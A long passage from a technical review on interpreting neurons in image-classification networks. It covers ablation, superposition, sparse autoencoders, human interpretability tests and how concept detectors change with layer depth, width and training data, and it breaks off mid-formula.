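The size of a single weight is a poor guide to its importance, although large weights are often assumed to be important because a weight near zero passes on almost nothing. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights, which they call "weight-level neurons", by size and by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. At most about 25% of the top tenth in one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. For whole filters, Zhou and colleagues found some support for the assumption in AlexNet, where the total size of a filter's weights was related to the damage from removing it.

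Chen and colleagues also removed the largest tenth of the weights and retrained the networks. Accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Nearly all the permanent damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the rest. So retraining can make up for most losses, as in VGG-19, but apparently not for the loss of a few very large weights.

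Ablations in early layers often do more damage, so a group of neurons can look special just because many of them are in early layers. *Neuron Shapley* is open to this objection, since its top filters were more common in early layers and its comparison group was random. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) controls for this in a language model. It compares removing 2,672 neurons that have counterparts in another model with removing five random sets that each have the same number of neurons in every layer as the original set. Removing the neurons with counterparts still did much more damage. The same control would work in an image classifier.

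In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) change a layer's activity along a direction, which usually involves many neurons, instead of switching off one neuron. They use two directions for each concept. One measures how strongly the concept is present, and the other is the direction in which the activity changes when there is more of it. They move the activity along the second direction and measure how the class probabilities change. They count a concept as influential only if this change differs significantly from the change that random directions produce. A positive result is evidence that the network uses the concept, but it does not identify any single neuron that the network needs.

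## Is a concept held by one neuron or by many?

A layer with 256 neurons produces 256 numbers at each position of an image. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and its activation on image x is

$$s_v(x) = \sum_i v_i\, a_i(x)$$

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is its weight. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Labelling neurons one by one makes sense only if this special case has something to recommend it.

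Early evidence suggested that a concept is held by many neurons rather than one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single neurons in late layers with those that most activated random directions, which are mixtures of many neurons. In a network for handwritten digits, one neuron's top images shared a diagonal stroke, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. They concluded that there is "no distinction" between single neurons and random mixtures, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

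However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the top few. With just ten digits, almost any small group of top-ranked images will have something in common.

### Rotating a layer

Network Dissection allows a stricter test because it scores a direction on a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the activity of the 256 neurons in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, so that each new channel was a random mixture of all the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions matched concepts as well as neurons do. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Ten repeats on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet also produced significant drops.

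A rotation loses no information, because the opposite rotation undoes it. Suppose one neuron responds only to snow and another only to beds, and someone rotates the pair by 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{\text{snow} + \text{bed}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\text{bed} - \text{snow}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A photograph of snow now gives (0.71, −0.71), and a photograph of a bed gives (0.71, 0.71). The first channel responds equally to both, so it would lose its label, but the two channels together still separate snow from beds.

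Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network can still be trained to classify accurately from rotated activity. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365 and retrained the fully connected layers on top. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activity and to 51.7% with the rotated activity. The match between neurons and concepts is therefore a real property of the axes that training produced, but the network could be almost as accurate without it.

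The experiment also helps explain the 2013 result. Some random mixtures, such as one for heads, had top images that looked highly consistent, but their IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron.

But the rotation compares neurons only with random mixtures, which spread their weight over the whole layer. A carefully chosen mixture could still match a concept better than any single neuron does.

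### Why neurons match concepts at all

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) suggest that the ReLU favours the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately. Three neurons can have eight combinations of positive and negative values. The ReLU leaves the all-positive combination unchanged and turns the all-negative one into zeros. Of the other six, three leave two neurons active and three leave only one. When only one neuron is active for a set of images, it alone has to represent whatever distinguishes those images.

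This predicts that neurons should be easier to interpret if they tend to be active when the rest of the layer is quiet. Klindt and colleagues found this relationship in an early layer of a ResNet-50, using an automatic measure of interpretability.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A layer has a few hundred or a few thousand neurons, and photographs may contain more kinds of things than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra concepts by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap.

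Suppose two neurons have to represent wheels, snow and beds. Two axes at right angles have room for only two concepts, but three directions fit at angles of 120 degrees:

$$d_{\text{wheel}} = (1,\,0), \quad d_{\text{snow}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_{\text{bed}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's direction and adds up the results.

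| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Wheel reading | Snow reading | Bed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Snow | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bed | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Wheel and snow | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 readings are interference from the overlap. A ReLU in the next layer turns them into zeros, so each concept can be read perfectly when it appears alone. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise describes nonlinearities as the way networks limit interference. When the image contains two concepts, both readings fall to half strength, and when it contains three, all the readings cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear together.

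(Neurons that have passed through a ReLU cannot be negative. Adding a constant of 1 to both neurons would keep every value in the table positive, and the next layer could subtract it again.)

Someone who examined only the neurons in this example would find one for wheels and one for snow, and conclude that nothing responds to beds. If all three directions rotate by 60 degrees, neuron 1 gives 0.5 for wheels, −1 for snow and 0.5 for beds. The neuron is now polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two unrelated things, but the readings along the three directions have not changed. This could explain the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats and cars, or the fc6 neuron for which Nguyen and colleagues generated a picture combining a yellow dog and a bathtub.

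A concept can involve many neurons without being in superposition. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about the internal workings of neural networks, distinguishes superposition from composition, in which independent features combine to represent an object. The ski-resort neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees look like composition, since recognising a ski resort takes several neurons but each can have a clear meaning.

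### Learning a mixture for each concept

The most direct way to find a better direction is to train one. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for the Broden concepts, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. To outline a concept such as "dog", they marked where each neuron exceeded its Network Dissection cut-off T and learned a weight for each neuron:

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

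Here A_k is the activation map, the bracketed term is 1 where the map exceeds the cut-off and 0 elsewhere, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Pixels with values above 0.5 count as dog. The researchers also trained mixtures that predict only whether a concept appears anywhere in the image.

On images not used for training, the mixture in conv5 did at least as well as the best single neuron for 75.7% of concepts in the outlining task and 88.1% in the yes-or-no task. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects.

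In the outlining task, average performance peaked when a mixture used 8 of the 256 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Individual neurons also contributed to several concepts. Neuron 66, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests that it represents something broader than any one of those labels.

The best single neuron for dogs or trains missed the object entirely in many images, often because its activation never reached the cut-off. The mixtures of neurons gave sensible outlines even for many of the harder images.

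Trained mixtures have an advantage because labelled examples determine all their weights. They can also pick up information that the network never uses, which was also the problem with HINT's "mammal" classifier. The single-neuron scores were still informative. For 82% of concepts in conv5, neurons that matched the concept better by themselves also tended to get larger weights in the mixture.

### Splitting one neuron into several

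Net2Vec needs a list of concepts with labelled images. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a polysemantic neuron and separates its meanings by which neurons in the layer below activate it. If a neuron responds to both lipstick and boars, different lower-layer neurons should activate it for each.

For each of the 100 images that activate neuron k most, PURE calculates how much every neuron i in the layer below contributes:

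$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

It then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into clusters, usually two, and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. A new image goes to the cluster with the most similar contributions. In ResNet-50, this separated lipstick from boars. It also separated white spots on dark round objects from white spots on birds' wings. These two are related enough that one might call the original neuron a detector for white spots.

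An older method clusters the activity of the whole layer, which also reflects parts of the image that are irrelevant to the neuron. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, an airplane or a boat elsewhere could make two similar images look different. PURE's clusters were more visually consistent when measured with CLIP, but Dreyer and colleagues did not test them on people. Asking for two clusters also produces two, whether or not the neuron has two meanings.

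### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning looks for all of a layer's directions at once, without labels. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the layer's activity a as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a learned direction, usually called a feature, f_i is how active it is, and b is a constant. There are more features than neurons, but training penalises their total activation:

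$$\text{loss} = \Big\lVert a - b - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. In the two-neuron example, a sparse autoencoder with three features could in principle recover the directions for wheels, snow and beds.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet, each with two to eight times as many features as the layer has neurons. This network was a natural choice because researchers had already studied its curve detectors. Those neurons have gaps between their preferred orientations, and sparse autoencoder features filled several of them.

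Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, so the third may have been a product of the settings. Gorton looked at images from the whole range of each feature's activation, which avoids the problem with top images. But the results are selected examples, and Gorton does not claim to have tested systematically how common they are.

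Gorton at first trained on one of GoogLeNet's filter sizes at a time, but training on all of them together showed that many features are spread across filter sizes. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their positive weight on the 5×5 filters. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports examples of superposition across layers.

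Adding more curve features may not be the best way to fill the gaps, however, because a curve can have any orientation and the list of detectors could always be longer. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that GoogLeNet's curve detectors all read from one continuous structure, where position represents the curve. Their method groups directions into blocks, allows only a few blocks to be active at once, and lets the values within an active block vary freely. The concepts they found in DINOv3, a vision transformer, typically needed two to four dimensions.

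On artificial data with known structures, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each structure, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data followed the assumptions behind the block methods, so the comparison shows how a sparse autoencoder can fail, but not how often it does in a real network.

### Do people understand mixtures better?

The best evidence from human participants on convolutional networks comes from *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024). For each of 80 neurons in a ResNet-50, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, another form of dictionary learning, to describe the layer's activity on these images with ten directions and no negative weights. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

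Participants did the two-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, either for the neurons or for the mixtures. In the original task, people can sometimes answer from the subject of the photographs alone. If a neuron responds to fish scales, for example, the strongly activating photographs may all show fish while the weakly activating ones show dogs. Colin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with weakly activating photographs of the same or related subjects. They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392.

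| Test | Correct with neurons | Correct with mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, related subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, related subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The mixtures also became easier to understand in later layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend. The mixtures influenced the class scores at least as much as the neurons did, so participants were learning about patterns that affect the network's output.

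Still, the gain was only 4 to 9 percentage points, and people understood many single neurons well. The reference photographs for strong responses came from the top 150 images. A mixture can seem to respond to one thing in those images and still respond to other things elsewhere, as the rotated head detector did. Colin and colleagues also fitted a separate small dictionary around each neuron, so their result may not hold for one dictionary that covers a whole layer.

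ResNet-50's mixtures were spread over more neurons than VGG-16's. On a scale from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single neuron, ResNet-50 averaged 0.40 and VGG-16 averaged 0.45. Comparing the two networks by single neurons could therefore put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

### What automatic scores measure

Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a score that used another network to measure how similar a direction's top five images were. The score agreed with people's choices only moderately, and best in early layers, so the researchers concentrated on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used K-means to sort the images into 256 groups with similar activity and took the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder.

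K-means has an advantage because it groups images that the network represents similarly, and the score is higher when images look alike. Klindt and colleagues also found that K-means directions scored higher than neurons even in an untrained network, so their higher scores alone are poor evidence that training put concepts into superposition. Training did shift what the directions responded to, from simple properties such as colour towards the object's class.

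They also tried adding neurons together in pairs. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the better of the two neurons, but a fair number were easier. The neurons that were easiest to interpret on their own gained the least from pairing. This suggests that some neurons are already good directions and that mixing them with others only makes them less clear.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders measure interpretability at all. They tested three types of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image collections. One model described small image patches in words, and a language model used the descriptions to explain what a feature responds to. The language model then used that explanation to predict the feature's activation on other images.

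The autoencoders reconstructed 89% to 99% of the variation in the networks' activity, but the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Most of the usual scores were only weakly or moderately related to one another. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that people will understand the features.

The low correlations might partly reflect poor descriptions of the patches. A survey of 16 people supported the method, but it covered only two features. Chiaburu and colleagues did not score the transformers' own neurons or any convolutional network, so their results weaken the case for sparse autoencoders but don't show that single neurons do better.

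### When a single neuron is enough

Mixtures of neurons can represent concepts that no single neuron matches, and they can separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Studying neurons only one at a time can therefore miss some of what a layer represents. Mixtures also did better in the human tests, at least for strong responses.

Single neurons have practical advantages. A neuron is a fixed part of the network, while a sparse autoencoder's features depend on the number of features and the strength of the sparsity penalty, as with Gorton's double-curve feature. In many networks, each neuron in the last convolutional layer also has a single weight for each class. Ablating single neurons hurt performance on particular classes more than removing random directions did.

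As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, Network Dissection relies on interpretable neurons emerging during training. Many do, and it is reasonable to analyse one by itself if its label holds for moderate as well as strong activations, a combination of neurons does not match the concept much better, and ablation shows that the network uses the neuron. Failing to find a matching neuron is much weaker evidence about whether a layer represents a concept. If no single neuron matches "bed", the layer may still represent beds, as the two neurons in the example did together.

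## Which concepts do neurons detect at each depth?

Single neurons capture only part of what a layer represents, but researchers can count the neurons that detect each concept in the same way in every layer and every network. Within one network, these counts change clearly from early to late layers. Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret because a deep network usually differs from a shallow one in more than depth.

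### From colours to objects

For each layer of the AlexNet trained on Places205, Zhou and colleagues sorted the accepted human descriptions from 2014 by type.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical receptive field (pixels) | 11 | 51 | 99 | 131 | 163 |
| Neurons in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
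| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No accepted description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |

From conv1 to conv5, the number of colour neurons falls from 36 to 12 and the number of object neurons rises from 2 to 114. Because the layers differ in size, the shares are more informative than the counts. Colour neurons make up 38% of conv1 and 5% of conv5, while object neurons go from 2% to 45%. Conv4 has more object neurons than conv5, but they make up only 33% of the layer because it has 50% more neurons in total.

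These figures are based on what people saw in each neuron's top images, not on the IoU threshold. They also depend on the criteria, since the 2014 study counted 141 object neurons at the end of the same network. The two "object" neurons in conv1 are especially doubtful, because hardly any object fits in an 11-pixel window and new raters approved their descriptions only half the time.

For VGG-16, Bau and colleagues used the automatic method and counted distinct concepts rather than neurons. The three layers in the last block have 512 neurons each, so layer size doesn't affect the comparison. Neurons in the first, conv5_1, matched 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Those in the last, conv5_3, matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Objects peaked at conv5_3, where their number was nearly double that of two layers earlier. Parts peaked at conv5_1, but the difference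 of three is too small to mean much.

Some concepts are clearest in the middle of a network. One example is *high-low frequency* patterns, which have fine detail on one side and a smooth surface on the other. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) tested for them with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a layer's activity. The probes were most accurate in the intermediate layers and did comparatively badly in the earliest and latest ones. For snakes, accuracy rose steadily with depth, possibly because the networks had learned to classify snakes. Probes can combine many neurons, but other researchers had found single neurons that detect high-low frequency patterns in the intermediate layers of an Inception network.

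### Class selectivity from layer to layer

The number of classes that activate a neuron also changes with depth. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. They took each neuron's 100 top-activating images and counted the classes among them:

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

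Here N is the number of images and M is the number of classes they come from. A neuron scores 1 if all the images come from one class and 0 if each comes from a different class. A hundred random ImageNet photographs would come from about 95 classes, for a score of about 0.05.

Class-selective neurons were very rare in the first two layers, although one conv2 neuron responded to digital clocks. About 5% of conv3 neurons were quite selective, and over half of conv5 neurons scored above 0.6. A neuron that scores 0.6 can still have about 40 classes among its 100 images, so these neurons are more selective than chance but don't usually represent a single class. One might respond to 40 breeds of dog. About a fifth of conv5 neurons had fewer than 20 classes.

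Colour-selective neurons became less common with depth, falling from about 40% of neurons in conv1 to 30% in conv2 and around 20% in the deeper layers. That is a smaller decline than in the AlexNet table, perhaps because the methods treat mixed cases differently. Rafegas and colleagues found a conv4 neuron for red mushrooms, which a person might describe as a mushroom neuron. Colour also helps the network recognise objects. Its top-1 error rose from 27.5% to 51.1% when the team removed the colour from the photographs.

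*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018) did a similar analysis of VGG-16. It also took each neuron's top 100 images and measured how evenly they were spread over the classes. "Single-faceted" neurons, which respond mainly to one class, became more common in later layers, and "multi-faceted" neurons became less common. However, the most multi-faceted neurons in late layers were about as multi-faceted as the most multi-faceted ones in early layers.

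A multi-faceted neuron in this sense need not be polysemantic. For example, a neuron for vertical edges responds to one simple pattern that occurs in almost every class. The decline in multi-faceted neurons therefore shows that neurons in late layers are more closely tied to classes, but not that they are less likely to mix unrelated concepts.

Both studies used only top images. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) instead averaged activations over whole classes, as Morcos and colleagues had done. They tracked a ResNet-50 through training and found that selectivity rose sharply in all four of its modules in the first few epochs (passes through the training images). It then fell quickly in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

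Ablating the selective neurons did more damage than ablating random neurons in the last module, but less in the first three. Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in the early and intermediate layers. Accuracy fell when the penalty applied from the start of training, but not substantially when it began at epoch 5. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from an early stage of training, when they were needed.

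### Why do object neurons come late?

Receptive field size partly explains this. In VGG-M, the receptive field grows from 7 pixels in conv1 to 27, 75, 107 and finally 139 in conv5. Seven pixels are enough to detect a patch of colour or an edge, but too few to detect an object such as a dog.

Composition is another part. Suppose that one layer has neurons for wheels and bicycle frames, each with an activation of 1 when its part is present. A neuron in the next layer could combine them as

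$$a_{\text{bicycle}} = \max(0,\; a_{\text{left wheel}} + a_{\text{right wheel}} + a_{\text{frame}} - 2)$$

A neuron that detects an arrangement of three parts has an activation of 1 if all three are in the right places and 0 if any is missing. It has to be in a later layer than the neurons that detect the parts. Likewise, the neurons that detect wheels depend on neurons in an earlier layer that detect curves.

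Vision transformers make it possible to separate these explanations because every layer can use the whole image. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the neurons of four vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect and analysed a ResNet-50 for comparison. Colours were the main type of concept in the transformers' first layer and had almost vanished by the last, where objects, animals and plants were much more common. The progression from colours to objects therefore doesn't require a small receptive field.

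The transformers also avoid the problem of unequal layer sizes, since all 12 layers have 768 neurons. Early layers still detected fewer than 100 different concepts, and late layers detected about twice as many. The early neurons were no harder to label, but they shared labels more often. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons were labeled "green".

Receptive fields and composition explain why object neurons are rare in early layers, but not why late neurons detect objects, since a late layer could pass on colours and textures instead. The training task seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors in their last convolutional layer but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour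 detectors, as expected given its grey input.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) found a related difference in which images each layer represents as similar. In early layers, these images tended to share simple properties such as warm colours or smooth textures. This tendency weakened considerably in the later layers of a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), both trained with class labels. It stayed strong until the late layers of DINOv2 and iGPT, which were trained without labels.

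Neurons do not learn concepts in the order in which those concepts appear across the layers. Zhou and colleagues followed AlexNet's conv5 through training and found no stage at which its neurons detected textures or materials before they detected objects. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Individual neurons did change which concepts they detected, and two that first detected roads later detected cars and airplanes.

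### Which networks have the most detectors?

Zhou and colleagues also ranked five networks by the number of unique detectors in their last convolutional layers. The ranking does not exactly follow network depth.

| Rank by unique detectors | Network | Layers with weights | Neurons in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 |
| 2 | DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 |
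| 3 | VGG-16 | 16 | 512 |
| 4 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 |
| 5 | AlexNet | 8 | 256 |

Zhou and colleagues write that deeper architectures "seem to have greater interpretability", meaning more unique detectors. The two very deep networks do have the most, and the shallowest has the fewest. But VGG-16 has more than GoogLeNet, which is deeper and also wider near its output, and ResNet-152 has more than the slightly deeper DenseNet-161.

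VGG-16 has the most unique detectors per neuron. It has twice as many final neurons as AlexNet, so it must have more than twice as many unique detectors. ResNet-152 has four times as many final neurons as VGG-16 but must have fewer than four times as many unique detectors. Extra neurons alone could therefore explain why ResNet-152 has more unique detectors than VGG-16, but they are a less likely explanation for why VGG-16 has more than AlexNet.

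Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the plain count may favour large networks. The ratio favours small layers, because neurons are more likely to duplicate one another as a layer grows. Suppose that every neuron detects one of 100 equally likely concepts. A layer of 100 neurons would detect about 63 of them, a ratio of 0.63, while a layer of 400 would detect about 98, a ratio of only 0.25, even though its neurons are just as good. Repetition is common in real networks too. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of Network Dissection, points out that up to 37 neurons in ResNet match "airplane".

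### Width, batch normalisation and training data

In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by changing an AlexNet trained on Places365. They tripled its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons, removed the hidden fully connected layers, and connected the average of each activation map directly to the classes. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. In a later version, they also widened the other convolutional layers except the first. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point higher than the original network's, and the widened layers also had more detectors.

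A network can therefore gain many detectors without becoming deeper or much more accurate. Width may not be the only cause, though, because every final neuron in the new design has its own weight for each class, as in ResNet, and this could also affect which concepts the neurons learn.

Widening AlexNet's last layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. If the first explanation is right, a deeper network could make better use of the same width. Comparing the 2,048-neuron AlexNet with ResNet-152 would test depth better than the original ranking, since their last layers are equally wide.

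When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the number of detectors fell significantly, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that rescaling the activations makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, and a random rotation had destroyed most of the detectors in their earlier experiment. ResNet and DenseNet lead the ranking even though both use batch normalisation. If it has the same effect in them as in AlexNet, the ranking understates the benefit of their other features.

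Removing dropout from AlexNet gave it more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Training it again from different random starting weights made little difference to the detector totals, so the effects of batch normalisation and dropout are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run.

The number of unique detectors also depends on the training data. Networks trained on Places had more than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because recognising a scene often involves several objects. The list of concepts may contribute to the gap, because 468 of Broden's 1,197 concepts are scenes, while neurons for different breeds of dog would mostly count as a single concept, "dog". Fewer detectors don't always mean less useful features. The ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet had fewer object detectors than the one trained on Places, but its features worked best on some other collections of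 object photographs.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained the ImageNet AlexNet on Places, and 139 of its 256 conv5 neurons kept their concept. One that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog neurons became detectors for horses and cows. Most of the neurons that changed concept switched to one with a similar shape, texture or colour.

In *CAN*, Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) saw a similar effect of training data using a tool that compares neurons by their CLIP-Dissect labels. A model trained on artificial objects and one trained on natural objects both had neurons for underwater pictures, but these neurons matched snorkels and oxygen masks in the first model and anemone fish and sea slugs in the second.

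Just training a network longer on the same photographs can change the concepts it learns. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one more extensively than the other. The less trained network used one mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat. The more trained network had learned a separate concept for the dog. The two networks have the same depth and width, so someone comparing a shallow network with a deep one could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of depth.

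### Changing only the depth

In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016), an expert used CNNVis, a visualisation tool, to compare networks of different depths and widths that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. CNNVis groups a layer's neurons into clusters with similar activations and shows the image patches that activate them most. A cluster is "impure" if those patches come from different classes.

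| Network | Convolutional layers | Error | What the expert saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 7 | 11.94% | Many more impure clusters at the top than in the base network |
| Base | 10 | 11.33% | Only pure clusters at the top |
| Deep | 20 | 14.77% | Several redundant layers |
| Base with a quarter of the neurons | 10 | 17.39% | Several impure clusters at the top |
| Base with four times the neurons | 10 | 12.33% | Near-duplicate neurons in the early layers |

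The expert looked mainly at cars and trucks, which are easy to confuse. Many of the shallow network's top clusters mixed classes, which suggests that the network could not separate similar classes well. But mixed clusters are not specific to shallow networks, since the narrow network also had them and was as deep as the base network.

In several consecutive layers of the deep network, nearly all the weights were positive. The inputs to these layers were never negative, so the weighted sums were mostly positive and the ReLU set few of them to zero. This made the layers close to linear, so stacking them added very little. Extra layers therefore don't automatically produce more complex concepts. A 20-layer network with ResNet's shortcut connections might have turned out differently.

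CNNVis provides only weak evidence about depth. It relies on one expert's visual judgement and doesn't count the impure clusters. Also, the shallow network was the base network without its last group of layers, so its top layer corresponds to a middle layer of the base network. Impure clusters became rarer from layer to layer within that last group, so the difference between the two networks could reflect layer position as much as network depth.

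The ranking by unique detectors doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. Zhou and colleagues conclude that greater network depth encourages more complex concepts, but they base this mostly on differences between early and late layers of the same networks. Comparing ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers would be a better test. All three have 2,048 neurons in their final convolutional layer and use batch normalisation, so counting their detectors after identical training would come close to isolating depth. The Network Dissection ranking includes only the 152-layer version.

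Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, varied depth and width systematically, but compared the activity of whole layers instead of labelling neurons. Networks that were large for their training set, whether wide or deep, developed a "block structure", a run of layers that mostly preserve and pass on one dominant pattern of activity. The block was unique to each network, while layers outside it were often similar across networks of different sizes. Wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy made different errors, so depth seems to affect which images a network gets wrong, even when much of its internal activity resembles that of other networks.

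### Do different networks learn the same neurons?

Detector counts can't show whether two networks have the same neurons, because a "dog" neuron in one might respond to faces and a "dog" neuron in the other to fur. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares activation maps directly and needs no list of concepts. For neuron j in one network and neuron k in another, it calculates the correlation

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i,p}\big(A^{j}_{i,p}-\bar A^{j}\big)\big(B^{k}_{i,p}-\bar B^{k}\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,p}\big(A^{j}_{i,p}-\bar A^{j}\big)^2\,\sum_{i,p}\big(B^{k}_{i,p}-\bar B^{k}\big)^2}}$$

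where A and B are the two neurons' activations, i runs over images, p runs over positions, and the bars denote averages. The method keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches. It compares neurons from all layers, so a match can link different depths.

The study covered eight models: three ResNet-50s trained in different ways, two vision transformers and three image generators. It used 1,600 generated images to match neurons in each recognition model to neurons in a generator, and kept the generator neurons that had a match in every model. Merging near-duplicates typically left around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, noses and the colour red. Some were patterns like shading, which Network Dissection could miss because they are not on its list of concepts. The matching method can also miss concepts, since it finds only those that have a neuron in the generator.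 The study can't isolate the effect of depth, because its three convolutional recognition models all have 50 layers.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) found that concept similarity between models was highest in the early layers and gradually declined in later ones. In two vision transformers of different sizes, similar concepts appeared at similar relative depths, with layers 4 to 9 of the small one resembling layers 5 to 20 of the large one. Relative depths did not match across architectures. The first 25 layers of a ResNet-50 were most similar to just the first few layers of the small transformer.

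Models trained on different data also differ more in their later layers than in their early ones. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) applied Network Dissection to a model trained on ImageNet and one trained on data from an infant's experience. Their early layers were similar and detected mostly simple features such as colours. The differences grew in later layers, where the infant model detected fewer concepts, especially objects and scenes.

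The newest results concern size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* matched neurons between vision transformers and image generators of increasing size, up to about 5 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons followed a power law,

$$|R| = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

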